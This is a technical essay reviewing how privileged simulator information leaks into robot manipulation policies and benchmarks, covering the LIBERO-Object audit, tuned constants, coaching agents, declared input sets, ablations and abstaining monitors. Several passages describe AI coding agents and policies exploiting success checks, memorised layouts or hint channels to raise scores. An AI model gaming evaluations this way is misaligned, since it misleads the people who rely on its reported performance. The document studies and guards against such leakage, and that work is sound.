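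Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, asked how many false successes a detector can find from joint data alone and how many require a camera. The study uses two simulated tasks for ALOHA, a robot with two arms. In one the robot transfers a cube, and in the other it inserts a peg into a socket. The data came about as follows:

1. Before each episode, the simulator shifted and turned the object at random and varied its friction. The shifts were 1.5 cm for the cube and 0.5 cm for the peg. A scripted controller then carried out the task, so the failures resulted from physics. Bedi avoided simply relabelling good episodes as failures, because a detector would then learn the relabelling rule.
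2. Each episode received two labels. The robot's own flag came from a simple rule that uses joint data. The true outcome came from privileged state, namely the object's final pose relative to its target.
3. Bedi kept 500 episodes per task, all of which the robot had flagged as successful.
4. A detector learned to predict the true outcome from sensor data. It never received the object's pose, the random shifts or the type of failure.

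Privileged state is used here only to label the data and score the detectors. One detector received 39 statistics of joint speed over the whole episode: the root mean square, peak and standard deviation for each of the twelve arm joints and for all of them combined. The other received three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels. Bedi tested both on 150 episodes per task that were held back from training.

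| Task | False successes among flagged episodes | Detector input | Accuracy | False successes caught | True successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 47.6% | Joint speeds | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | 47.6% | Final image | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | 31.8% | Joint speeds | 76.0% | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | 31.8% | Final image | 97.3% | 93.8% | 99.0% |

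For the peg, a detector that always output "success" would be right 68% of the time, so using joint speeds adds only eight percentage points of accuracy. The percentages imply that the peg test set contained 48 false successes, of which the joint detector caught 31 and the image detector 45. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the joint detector's catch rate runs from about 50% to 77%. The study also used a single random seed.

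Bedi cautions against concluding from the cube results that joint data are nearly sufficient. The paper reports Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the spread within the groups, which corresponds to the ratio d/s in the formula above. In the first hundred steps of the cube task, the average speed feature is 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones, in normalised units. These values differ by about one part in a thousand, yet Cohen's d is 0.987, conventionally a large effect. Cohen's d is large because the simulator is deterministic and Bedi added no sensor noise, so episodes within each group are almost identical. Bedi concludes that a real robot's noise would hide such a small difference, and that the joint detector's catch rates of 97% and 65% are optimistic upper bounds.

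This conclusion fits the first hundred steps better than the next hundred, where the averages are 0.2002 and 0.1929, a difference of 3.6%, with nearly the same Cohen's d as in the first hundred. Each feature alone allows 69% accuracy. If a real sensor added an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each, accuracy would fall to 52% for the first feature, close to guessing, but only to 62% for the second. Some of the joint signal might therefore survive on hardware. Bedi did not repeat the test with noise, so the size of the loss is unknown.

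The image results are probably optimistic too. The detector finds the object by its colour, which is much easier in a clean rendered frame than under real lighting. But the image at least shows where the object ended up, so this detector does not depend on a tiny change in the arm's movement.

### Information in the arm's own pose

It is not obvious why joint speeds predict the outcome. Bedi attributes the cube result to the load on the arm, which changes when the transfer goes wrong. But the signal is already present in the first hundred steps, so load cannot be the full explanation if the arm is still on its way to the cube then. In the peg task, Cohen's d is above 1.3 in every hundred-step window, including the first.

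According to Bedi, another source in the peg task is the scripted controller, which steers toward the peg's true pose. If the peg starts 5 mm to the left, the arm moves 5 mm further left, and the joint readings reflect the shift. Since the starting position also affects whether the insertion works, the detector can predict failure from the joint readings during the approach, without direct access to privileged state.

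In the arm-and-cube example from the earlier sections, the camera's error is 1.5 cm, but the encoders locate the gripper to within 1 mm. If the controller steers to the true position x, a monitor can work out the cube's position to within about 1 mm from the joint angles. On the real robot, the policy steers to the estimate x̂, so the joint angles contain only x̂ and the monitor loses its best evidence of the cube's true position. Adding realistic encoder noise does not expose this leak, because real encoders are that precise. Engineers therefore have to record the monitor's training and test episodes with the policy that the robot will run. Bedi plans to replace the scripted controller with learned policies and to shift the object relative to the gripper without disturbing the arm.

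Policies that learn by imitation can come to rely on the same information. According to *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a policy that trains on noisy object readings uses the arm's pose as a second estimate of where the object is, because demonstrators steer toward the object. The weight it gives to the noisy reading is

α = V / (V + s²),

where V is the error variance of the estimate from the arm's pose and s² that of the reading. If the camera is off by 1.5 cm and the arm's pose by 1 cm, α is 0.31, so the policy relies mostly on the arm. This is sensible on recorded demonstrations, where the arm's pose reflects what the demonstrator knew. When the policy itself is in control, it has moved the arm there on the basis of its own faulty readings, so the pose adds little independent evidence. None of the 15 policies that the researchers could test kept the protection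 against persistent reading errors that it had shown on recordings, although seven followed the error only partly. Nothing leaks at run time in this case. The misleading result is the score on recorded demonstrations, where the arm's pose contains a demonstrator's knowledge that the policy will not have.

An arm's pose can also contain information that the policy put there itself, which is legitimate. In one of the policies that Li and colleagues trained, the gripper's position came to depend on the slot where the object belonged. The average positions for the two slots were 0.04 cm apart at the start of the transport phase and 2.07 cm apart by the end. The policy had received the slot as a permitted cue and was holding the arm slightly to one side, and it could later recover the slot from its joint readings.

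A probe would flag this as a leak, since it can predict the slot from the arm's pose after the cue is no longer visible. But storing the cue in the arm's pose would also work on hardware. With sensor noise of 2 mm, one reading of the initial separation allows only 54% accuracy, but the final separation is 2 cm, ten times the noise. This memory is crude, though, because the policy's movements differed from the demonstrator's by about the same distance. Another policy, which worked from images, separated its arm positions by 5.7 cm and still chose the slot no better than chance, so it stored the information without using it.

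Replaying the arm's commands can show whether a variable affects the joint angles through the policy's choices or through the physics. If a tester changes the slot in the cue but sends the arm the same commands, the joint angles stay the same, because the slot affects the arm only through the policy's choices. If the tester instead changes the mass of the object in the gripper, the arm sags by a different amount and the angles change. The tester then has to compare the size of that change with the noise floor of the real encoders.

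## Leakage during development through fixed layouts, feedback and tuned constants

A policy can contain privileged information before a test begins. Suppose the simulated cube always sits 42 cm from the base of the arm, and an engineer looks up that number and writes it into the program. The arm can then pick up the cube every time without the program reading the simulator's state during the test, even if the simulated camera is as poor as the real one. A neural network trained in the same scene can store the number in its weights, and a language model that keeps notes can record it there.

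Whether this constant is a leak depends on where the real cube will be. If a factory fixture holds the cube 42 cm from the arm, the constant is legitimate because anyone at the site can measure that distance with a ruler. If people put the cube down anywhere on the table, the robot won't have its position, and the simulated score can't be used to predict real performance.

Moving the cube slightly between tests does not prevent this. The gripper tolerates an error of 1.5 cm either way, so a single fixed target covers a 3 cm range of positions. When positions are spread evenly over a wider range of W cm, a blind policy that aims at the middle succeeds with probability 3/W. For a 4 cm range that is 75%, higher than the 68% achieved by the policy that uses the camera. For a 20 cm range it is 15%. A narrow range also makes a policy look less sensitive to camera error than it is, because the policy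 can fall back on aiming at the middle.

### The LIBERO-Object audit

LIBERO is a benchmark in which a simulated arm follows written instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Its four main suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, and the benchmark includes files that set the starting states. In the preprint *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues used these files to work out how well a policy could do by memorising where objects start.

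Their measure is the placement radius R, the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions in a task:

R = min over c of [ max over s of ‖x(s) − c‖ ].

Here x(s) is the object's position on the table in starting state s, and c is any fixed point. A single constant lies within δ of every starting position exactly when R ≤ δ, and the centre of the circle is such a constant. R can be larger than half the largest distance between two positions. For example, three positions at the corners of a triangle with 2 cm sides need a circle of radius 1.15 cm.

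Each task file also declares a region from which the simulator should draw the target's position. Allada and colleagues compared these regions with the starting states that LIBERO supplies. The last column of the table gives R for the object, such as the soup, that distinguishes a task from others in its suite.

| Suite | Declared side of region (mean) | Spread of supplied positions | Placement radius R |
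|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm (mean) | 1.49–4.49 cm |
| Goal | 2.0 cm | 3.0 cm (mean) | 0.00–2.48 cm |
| Long | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm (mean) | 2.85–3.28 cm |
| Object | 5.0 cm | 0.00–1.94 cm | 0.00–1.17 cm |

The Object suite defines placement squares of 5 by 5 cm, but the targets' starting positions cover very little of them. In six of the ten tasks, the target has the same position in every starting state, to the full precision of the file format. The ten targets occupy only two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks at each. A policy that can identify its task therefore needs only one bit of stored information to get within about a centimetre of the target. The zero in the Goal row is less suspicious, because some of those tasks involve a fixture that never moves, such as a stove.

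The team tested the consequence with a controller that involves no learning. It receives the task's number but no image or instruction, looks up the average starting positions of the target and the basket, and performs a fixed pick-and-place routine. The team ran it on the soup task, first from the supplied states and then from repaired ones, with the soup's position redrawn from the declared square. The repair changed only the two numbers that give the soup's position, and kept its centre at least 7.42 cm from any other region. Across the whole suite, the same repair widens the spread to 4.44–4.96 cm.

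| Source of the target position | Successes, supplied states | Successes, repaired states |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by task number | 25 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Trained goal predictor | 19 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| True positions, read once at the start | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |

In the paired lookup runs, 17 trials succeeded only before the repair and two only after it, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. The last row is an oracle condition, a run openly given privileged state. The same routine succeeds in every repaired scene when it has the right position, so the drop can't be explained by those scenes being harder to grasp in. The five lookup failures on the supplied states may have occurred because the controller also had to guess the basket's position, which varied by up to 2 cm from the centre of its range.

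The value of δ for this arm is less clear. The team shifted the lookup controller's grasp target by set distances in two tasks, with ten trials at each distance. At shifts of 1, 2 and 4 cm, successes fell from 10 to 9, 5 and 0 in one task, and from 6 to 5, 4 and 0 in the soup task. Success declines gradually, so no single tolerance separates safe shifts from harmful ones, and a small R means only that a shortcut is available. The soup results agree with each other. A random point in a 5 cm square is on average 1.9 cm from the centre, where the lookup controller aims. The controller succeeded in a third of the repaired trials, and in four of ten when the team shifted its target by 2 cm.

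The experiment covers one task and one controller, and the repaired states are not an official release. It also does not show that any trained policy uses the shortcut. The trained predictor's drop from 19 to 13 could be due to chance or to the predictor performing poorly on positions outside its training data.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), an independent study that moves LIBERO's objects and changes its instructions, makes the stronger claim that reported accuracies above 90% come largely from rote memorisation of fixed mappings from the training set. Allada and colleagues also cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2026), in which probes without access to the instruction solved LIBERO tasks at high rates. A drop in score after objects move is ambiguous in the same way as the predictor's, because a policy that locates objects by sight can also fail in an unfamiliar layout. The lookup experiment avoids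 this ambiguity because its controller has no visual input.

Current scores are so close to 100% that they do little to distinguish these explanations. *GeoMem-VLA* (2026) reports 99.6–99.8% on Spatial, Object and Goal, and an overall average 0.4 points above the next-best method. Fixed positions cannot fully explain such scores, because Spatial varies its targets more and scores there are just as close to 100%. But a success rate near 100% on the Object suite is still weak evidence that a policy can find an object.

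### Constants tuned with the true state

Engineers can also leak information through numbers that don't depend on a particular layout, such as the tolerance in the success check. If the evaluator accepts a cube placed within 3 cm of a mark, a policy whose programmer copied that number can release the cube 2.9 cm away and skip the final correction. This raises the score, although the robot's owner may have wanted the cube on the mark.

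Leakage can also come from comparing an estimate with the true state. Suppose the vision software's estimate x̂ of the simulated cube's position is on average 1.5 cm too far to the right, in addition to its random error. A policy that steers to x̂ then succeeds in 48% of attempts. An engineer compares x̂ with the true position x in a thousand simulated scenes and subtracts the average offset, which brings the success rate back to 68%. If the real camera has no such offset, the correction sends the arm 1.5 cm too far left, and the policy succeeds in 48% of attempts. Fresh simulated scenes would not reveal the mistake, because they all have the same offset. The engineer has to repeat the calibration on the hardware.

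Some development methods make this kind of carry-over likely. In *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent first develops a robot program using privileged object poses, then moves on to camera observations and randomised simulation. Changing the program's inputs does not by itself change the margins and offsets the agent chose in the first stage. The randomised stage should expose some of the bad values, but only if it varies the quantities they depend on.

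*RegHarness* has the most detailed published rules on leakage. In its system, language models write the robot's program during a trial, and a separate coding agent revises a shared skill library between runs. The table shows what the paper's definition of leakage forbids and allows at run time.

| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Object poses, sizes and joint states (such as how far a drawer is open) | Camera data and quantities computed from them |
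| Thresholds and intermediate values of the success check | The final success signal, including one for each condition of the task |
| Numbers tuned against ground truth | Constants set with reference to the success code or object geometry, but not copied from them |
| Facts about one episode that only the benchmark's files contain | The task text, the suite's name and the general requirements of a type of task |

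The definition also allows the robot's readings of its own body. By that standard, the developers found no leakage in their own system, but that finding depends on two of the allowances.

The allowance for constants "set with reference to" the success code is hard to enforce, because a tolerance of 2.9 cm carries nearly the same information as a copied 3 cm. The paper discloses that, during development, its coding agent could read success checks, full logs and, for a second benchmark called MolmoSpaces, the ground truth. The leakage audit had no explicit ban on reading object positions directly from the simulator until the fourth of five rounds of revision.

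One disclosed constant falls just outside the definition. A rule rejects a grasp if the closed gripper's reading is below 0.03, which suggests that the fingers are empty. The coding agent chose this threshold from gripper readings in earlier runs of the benchmark. The threshold is therefore tuned to the benchmark's objects, but not against ground truth, because gripper readings are deployable inputs. In three failed trials of a version with the original skills, the rule rejected a grasp that had lifted the bowl.

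The allowance for the final success signal probably matters more. The system's controller reads the benchmark's success check after every tested step, about 15 times per trial, and ends the trial as soon as the check passes. In 56 of the 260 successful trials, the trial ended after a step that the auditing model had not proposed to keep. Some of those trials would probably have succeeded anyway, but the developers ran no comparison without the signal. Wu and colleagues' benchmark forbids this kind of query.

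A real robot can have such a signal if somebody watches it. In the hardware trials, an operator judged each attempt, and the verdict on the first determined whether the robot got a second and final attempt. The system succeeded in 28 of 45 trials, compared with 21 for the agent team it builds on, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator's verdict after a whole attempt helps much less than an automatic check after every step, so the robot that achieved the 87% success rate in simulation had better information than the real one.

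### Hints from a coach that knows the state

A language model that has seen the simulator's state can also leak it in words. In *Skill2Real*, the Verifier, which turns privileged evidence into feedback, may refer only to public observations and the documented results of the robot's functions. The template for the agent's written memory also includes an instruction not to retain hidden facts about a scene or coordinates specific to one starting state.

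However, limiting the coach's vocabulary doesn't limit how much information it can pass on. Suppose the cube is hidden somewhere along a 20 cm strip, and after each failed attempt the coach writes "too far left" or "too far right", both of which are public language. If the arm starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, three hints narrow the range to 2.5 cm, and the fourth attempt always succeeds. The agent can then save the note "reach just past the edge of the tray" in its memory. The note contains no coordinate, but it is enough to solve that scene.

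*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* automatically rejects any new version of the agent's memory that contains simulator names, evaluator terms, absolute positions, distances from the robot or a scene identifier. An identifier could turn the memory into a lookup table like the one in the LIBERO experiment. The filter also rejects fixed arm assignments, because "use the left arm" can reveal which side of the table the object is on when the robot has two arms.

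Skills written as code must also pass a physical test. The system fits a skill's parameters to a demonstration, then repeats the fit with the whole demonstration shifted across the table. It rejects the fit if any parameter shifts with the demonstration by more than 1 cm, since that parameter must be storing a position. It then tries the skill on up to three other demonstrations in which the object is at least 5 cm away, and discards the skill if it works on none of them. This catches stored positions however they are written, including in forms that a word filter misses because its programmers didn't anticipate them.

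At test time the system refuses any privileged call, including one that a tool makes for another tool. The paper is inconsistent about the first learning stage, in which the agent practises on the scene from the demonstration. According to the main text, every acting agent is limited to deployable data, but according to an appendix, the agent has privileged tools in that stage. The scored runs use different scenes, and their tools have no privileged access.

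Both papers measured what the coach contributes. Without its Verifier, Skill2Real's success on new long tasks fell from 56.3% to 39.0%. Without ground-truth data in its learning stages, World In-Context Learning's success on ten tasks was 86.5%, compared with 86.0% with the data, a difference of one episode in 200. The second comparison is the better test of privilege because it removed only the data and kept the reviewing model. Skill2Real removed the reviewer altogether, and it acknowledges that separating the reviewer's effect from that of the privileged data would require a Verifier restricted to public observations.

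### Testing on held-out scenes

A coach that knows the state can still give legitimate advice. In the earlier example of the cube behind the screen, a student that copies a teacher with access to x never learns to look. A coach with the same access could notice that the arm keeps reaching to the wrong side and write "if a screen blocks the view, lean over before reaching". The real robot can follow this rule, and it helps in scenes the coach has never seen, whereas "the cube is behind the left end of the screen" helps only in the scene it describes.

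Held-out scenes, which play no part in development, separate the two. Engineers first freeze the policy with everything it has stored, M. They then draw new scenes at random from the range the robot will meet. If S is the state of such a scene, M and S are independent, so

I(M; S) = 0,

and the stored content cannot reveal where this particular cube is. M may still contain the range itself, for example that cubes are usually near the middle of the table, because the real robot's developers can know that too.

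Test scenes with new numbers can still have the target in the same place as the development scenes. In six LIBERO-Object tasks, the target has the same position in all 50 starting states, so a tester who developed a policy on 25 of them and tested it on the other 25 would not be testing it on a new target position. The tester therefore has to compute R for the test scenes. Reusing scenes causes a similar problem. If someone tries twenty versions of a policy on the same fifty scenes and publishes the best score, those scenes have become development scenes, even though no version read a coordinate.

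RegHarness shows both good and bad practice. It used only the first starting state of each LIBERO-PRO task for debugging, but also tested on others. Here I compare its refined skills with the original ones by the number of tasks solved out of 60.

| Control loop | First state (used for debugging) | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 22 → 47 | 24 → 44 | 25 → 44 |
| Step-by-step loop | 31 → 54 | 33 → 53 | 41 → 51 |

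The gain is largest on the debugging state in both rows, as one would expect if some revisions fitted that state. But most of the gain carries over to other states, so the skills contain much more than stored facts about one layout. The MolmoSpaces result is weaker evidence because the developers revised the system against its failures in 40 scenes and then tested it on the same scenes, five times each. It succeeded in 144 of 200 trials, which the paper describes as in-sample.

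World In-Context Learning used separate scenes for practice and testing, then ran its frozen memories on four more sets of scenes. Success rates ranged from 83.0% to 85.2%, compared with 83.6% in the main test under the same visual conditions. Skill2Real went further and tested on tasks that were not used in training.

Held-out simulated scenes cannot expose a fact that is true in every simulated scene and false on the robot, such as the camera offset. For those, the engineer has to vary the quantity in simulation or measure it on the hardware. Applied to the cube, the criterion gives these results:

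| Stored content | In new simulated scenes | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Lean over if a screen blocks the view" | Still helps | Legitimate |
| "The cube is 42 cm from the base" | Fails if the cube moves | Legitimate only if a fixture holds the cube there |
| "Subtract 1.5 cm from the camera's estimate" | Still helps | Legitimate only if measured on the real camera |
| "Release within 2.9 cm of the mark" | Still helps | Legitimate only if the task's written requirements allow it |

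A tester can also run the best constant as a policy and report its score next to that of the policy being tested. With the cube's position spread over 20 cm, the constant scores 15% and the camera policy 68%, so most of that 68% must come from the camera. In the LIBERO soup task, the constant scored 83%.

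## Declaring the permitted inputs and removing them one at a time

Leaks are hard to find when nobody has written down what the policy is supposed to receive. A declared feature set is a published list of every input a policy or monitor may use, with each input's source, units, rate and error. Reviewers can compare the code with the list, and testers can remove the listed fields one at a time to see which ones the score depends on.

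### A feature set for the cube task

The table below lists the permitted inputs for the arm that picks up the cube and for a monitor that reports whether the fingers are holding it. The numbers are invented; in practice, an engineer would measure them on the real robot.

| Field | Source | Frame and units | Rate and delay | Error | Status | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist image | Camera | Camera, pixels | 30 per second, 50 ms | Blur and noise of the real camera | Measured | Policy, monitor |
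| Joint angles (7) | Encoders | Joint axes, degrees | 50 per second, 5 ms | Steps of 0.088°, constant offset | Measured | Policy |
| Joint speeds (7) | Successive joint angles | Joint axes, degrees per second | 50 per second, 15 ms | Steps of 4.4° per second | Derived | Policy |
| Gripper opening | Finger encoder | Between fingertips, cm | 50 per second, 5 ms | 0.1 cm | Measured | Policy, monitor |
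| Estimated cube position x̂ | Image, joint angles, calibration | Arm's base, cm | 10 per second, 150 ms | Standard deviation 1.5 cm | Derived | Policy |
| True cube position x | Simulator | Table, cm | Every physics step, none | None | Privileged | Evaluator |
| Finger contact with cube | Simulator | Yes or no | Every physics step, none | None | Privileged | Evaluator, training labels |

The delay column is easy to neglect, but it affects the score. Suppose the arm moves at 20 cm/s and the vision software uses the joint angles to locate the camera. If the software combines a 50 ms old image with the current angles, its position estimate is off by 1 cm in the direction of travel, and the success rate falls from 68% to 58%. In a simulator that delivers the image and the angles at the same instant, this mistake has no effect, so nobody notices it.

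The list should also include stored constants, such as the camera's calibration or a fixed distance to the cube, and the source of each. Otherwise a constant that someone tuned against the true state will not appear in the declaration.

### Allowlists and derived fields

An allowlist is code that builds the policy's observation by copying only the declared fields into a new record. If the code instead copies everything the simulator returns and deletes the forbidden fields, any field added by a software update reaches the policy by default. In the earlier example, where an engineer forgot to delete the cube's three coordinates, an allowlist would have passed the other 15 numbers and left the coordinates out.

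*Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robots that do laboratory work such as weighing samples and loading centrifuges, uses an allowlist of this kind. Its policies receive images, the robot's state, the public instructions and a permitted history. Separate records hold the deliberate help given in oracle runs and the evaluator's data, such as hidden masses. The checks run on the final message to the policy, so they also cover anything added while the software maps the camera images or assembles the prompt.

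However, an allowlist checks a field's name and format, not how its value was computed. Suppose the vision software saves time by searching only a small crop of the image, and a simulation script centres that crop on the cube's true position, x. The resulting estimate, x̂, has the right name and units and comes from an image. But a detector that always returned the centre of the crop would be exactly right, because the crop's position already encodes x.

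Engineers therefore need a provenance record for every derived field that traces its computation back to its starting points. For x̂, these are the image, the joint angles, the calibration and the weights of the detection network. If the real robot will lack any of a field's starting points, the field is privileged and not deployable, no matter how many steps lie between them. The same rule applies to the monitor. If the policy retries whenever the monitor reports a failed grasp, that report is an input to the policy, and everything the monitor uses belongs in the report's provenance record.

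The balance in *Labference* is a derived field done properly. The simulator knows the mass of every object, so it could simply display the sum. Instead, the display starts from the force F on a joint under the weighing tray:

m = 1000 · (F − F_empty) / g,

where F_empty is the force with an empty pan, g is the acceleration due to gravity and m is in grams. The software then smooths the result with a time constant of 0.25 seconds and rounds the display to 0.1 g. A weight that misses the pan does not change the reading, pressing on the pan does, and a 50 g weight reads about 49 g after one second. The policy has to wait for a stable value, as it would with a real balance.

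### DeCoNav-Act's information contract

Wu and colleagues published a declaration for their household benchmark that assigns each quantity a status and a condition it has to meet. These are six of its rows, slightly shortened:

| Quantity | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's pose relative to the robot's base | Derived | Fixed calibration plus joint angles, with no query of the simulator's world pose |
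| Robot's position over time | Derived | An estimator that works from sensors and logs its inputs |
| Object outlines and poses | Derived | Learned perception or geometry, from observations only |
| Room layout and fixed obstacles | Declared prior | No positions of task objects, no exact robot position |
| Success check | Evaluator only | No queries during the run |
| True poses, grasp states, waypoints | Oracle diagnostic | Only in runs labelled as such |

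The "declared prior" status is for information that some robots will have and others will not. For example, the benchmark reports results with and without a floor plan rather than deciding whether using one is fair. Data about the robot, such as its shape, joint limits and controller settings, are public because the manufacturer can supply them. The contract also requires each camera's resolution, field of view, timing and sensor model, and the code that marks an invalid depth reading.

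It also specifies what happens when an input is missing. If no sensor-based position estimator is available, a team that uses the exact pose instead must report the result in a different category, such as "localization-assisted". Areas that no camera has covered stay unknown on the map, and a fixed rule determines how the planner treats them.

The audit records where every field comes from and how the software constructs every planner input. Some tests check a declaration by recomputing the value. For example, the tester calculates the camera's pose from the joint angles and compares it with the pose the policy received. A failed check suspends the benchmark's "sensor-grounded" label until the fault is fixed.

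### Monitors that can abstain

Another reason a monitor needs a declaration is that it must report something even when its evidence is missing. Suppose the camera drops out in 20 of 100 grasps and the monitor reports "success" by default. If 32% of grasps fail, about six of those 20 reports will be false.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that control smart-home devices and compared a simulator's verdicts with what happened in a real home. Each monitor declares its observation channel, which is either the state a device reports or an independent witness such as a camera. A monitor can return "pass", "fail" or "abstain", and it abstains if a required reading or a valid witness is missing.

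The channel matters because two channels can disagree about the same event. In five trials of one test, an agent switched off a light and checked the result a tenth of a second later. The simulator counted all five as successes and the software's reported state usually agreed, but a camera showed the light still on each time, though it was off a moment later. A monitor that reported only "success", without the channel and time, would have hidden this disagreement.

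A camera also has to be tested before its images can be used as evidence. Zhan and colleagues photographed the light on and off and required the brightness to differ by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. Changing daylight made the camera fail such checks in two early sessions, and the team discarded both sessions.

The same kind of check works for the gripper. Suppose the finger encoder is accurate to 0.1 cm. Its readings for holding the 5 cm cube and for closing on nothing differ by 50 times that error, so the encoder is precise enough to distinguish them. With a card 0.03 cm thick, the difference is smaller than the error. A monitor whose only declared input is the encoder should abstain in that case, and an engineer who wants an answer has to add another input, perhaps the camera. The results also have to include abstentions, because a monitor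 that answers only in easy cases looks more accurate than it is.

### Removing fields from a frozen policy

Once the inputs are declared, a tester can run an ablation, which means removing an input and measuring the change in performance. For now, the policy is frozen, so its program or network weights don't change. The tester runs it on the declared inputs, then removes or shuffles each field in turn, and finally adds privileged state as an oracle condition.

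The tester can remove a field by replacing it with a constant, such as its average, or shuffle it by substituting values from another run. Shuffling keeps the values realistic, whereas a constant may be a value that never appeared in training. But a shuffled field can contradict the other inputs, for example when the joint angles don't match the gripper's position in the image. Some of the drop in score may then come from the contradiction instead of the lost information.

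Suppose the cube can lie anywhere along a 20 cm strip, and we run the same test on four policies. The sensor-only policy steers to the position estimate x̂, which has the declared error of 1.5 cm. The half-leaking policy gets the true position x from a tool and steers to the midpoint between x̂ and x. The fully leaking policy ignores x̂ and steers to x. The last policy also steers to x̂, but its simulated camera has no error.

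| Run | Sensor-only | Half-leaking | Fully leaking | Error-free camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All declared inputs | 68% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| x̂ replaced by the middle of the strip | 15% | 30% | 100% | 15% |
| x̂ taken from another run | 14% | 27% | 100% | 14% |
| x̂ replaced by x (oracle) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without x̂, the sensor-only policy can do no better than the best fixed guess, which succeeds 15% of the time. The two leaking policies stay above that level, so they must be getting the position from another source. That source may not be a leak, because a policy can also find the cube without a camera by sweeping its fingers along the table until they touch it. The tester therefore has to remove the finger readings as well before drawing a conclusion.

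Small leaks are much harder to find this way. If the true position has a weight of one tenth, the ordinary score rises from 68% to 73%, but the score without x̂ rises only from 15% to 16.7%. Detecting the smaller rise reliably takes about 3,700 runs.

Removing one field at a time can also miss a leak when two fields carry the same information. Suppose a program takes the cube's position from a grasp-planning tool and, if that fails, from a collision map, and both get it from the simulator. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the program can still get the position from the other. The tester has to remove fields that could carry the same information together, as a group.

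Some removals reveal nothing about leaks. Without joint angles, almost any controller fails, whether or not it is honest.

### Retraining without the field

Removing a field from a frozen policy measures how much that policy depends on it. The loss in performance can be very different when a new policy is trained without the field, because the new policy can learn to compensate for the missing input.

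Suppose a policy averages the estimates of two cameras with independent errors of 1.5 cm and succeeds 84% of the time. If a tester replaces one estimate with the middle of the strip, the frozen policy keeps averaging and aims halfway between the cube and the middle, so its success rate falls to 30%. A policy trained with one camera steers to that camera's estimate and succeeds 68% of the time. The second camera therefore raises the success rate by 16 percentage points, much less than the 54-point drop in the frozen policy.

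An audit should test the frozen policy, because that policy will go onto the robot. But once the audit has found a leak, the frozen policy's score without the leaked field understates how well the method can work, so the engineer should retrain the policy without that field before judging the method.

In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) ran a retraining ablation on hardware. A robot hand had to screw nuts onto a bolt, and they trained separate policies with and without touch readings and with and without a short history of past readings. The table gives the average share of the required turns each policy completed with triangular nuts over ten trials.

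| Inputs | Turns completed |
|---|---|
| Current joint positions | 30% |
| Joint positions and touch | 66% |
| Joint positions and history | 80% |
| Joint positions, touch and history | 96% |

Removing touch from the full set of inputs lowers performance by 16 points and removing history lowers it by 30, but removing both lowers it by 66. Each input can partly compensate for the loss of the other, so removing them one at a time understates their combined contribution. The 16-point difference could be due to chance, because each policy had ten trials and results varied widely between trials.

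Adding a field is also difficult, because a frozen network has no place for a new input. The tester can only put the true value into an existing field, as in the last row of the cube table. Giving the policy an extra input requires retraining it. An agent based on a language model, however, can use a new tool as soon as it has the instructions.

### What privileged access is worth

Measuring only task success can hide the effect of removing privileged state. In DeCoNav-Act, the adapted ASPIRE and RAX agents, using the language model GPT-5.6-luna, reached far more navigation targets with the declared room map than without it, but neither agent completed any tasks in either condition. Even with the map, they completed fewer than 4% of the manipulation steps, so they nearly always failed at something the map couldn't help with.

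In the oracle condition described earlier, which used GPT-6.1-sol, the paper's own agent succeeded in 33.7% of trials, while ASPIRE rose from 0% to 13.3% and RAX from 0% to 14.3%. The paper's own agent failed to set things up for its teammate in 43 of 98 trials, and pose estimation errors can't explain those failures. Wu and colleagues conclude that the condition separates the agents' coordination designs by giving them the same low-level inputs. But their own agent also had the room map and a memory of routes, which the other two lacked, so coordination alone may not explain the difference between agents.

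The object poses, grasp states and waypoints were supplied together, so their separate effects are unknown. Besides describing the world, a waypoint contains part of the solution. *Labference* proposes testing four kinds of help separately: facts that the permitted sensors already reveal, a correct next operation, the exact location of the chosen target, and a reference program that carries out the chosen movement. Each run with help is paired with a run without it that starts from the same physical state, and the benefit is the average difference within each pair. The paper's first experiments do not include these comparisons.

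In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with two levels of access. Restricted access covers the instruction, camera images, robot feedback and a manual of permitted commands. Privileged access adds the simulator's state. The model worked on tasks in 11 simulations, including welding and football, and made three attempts of up to three hours at each task. The scene was reset after each attempt, but the model kept its notes and code. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

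| Access | First attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Privileged | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Restricted, after earlier privileged practice | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Privileged state thus raised the average score by about 0.2 points throughout, but a few tasks may account for most of the gain. In football and welding, the privileged agent earned the full score on its first attempt, but the restricted agent never did. If the restricted agent scored close to zero on both, those two tasks would contribute 0.18 points to the average gain over 11 tasks.

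It is also unclear what the gap measures. The paper defines privileged access to include the task's evaluation, but its discussion attributes the gap to the simulator's state alone. If agents could read the scoring rules, some of the gap comes from knowing what earns credit.

The last row of the table shows a difference similar to the one between freezing a policy and retraining it. When the privileged agent lost its access, its score fell almost to the level of an agent that never had access. Over the next two attempts, it adapted and overtook that agent. In football, it scored zero on its first restricted attempt and full marks on the next two.

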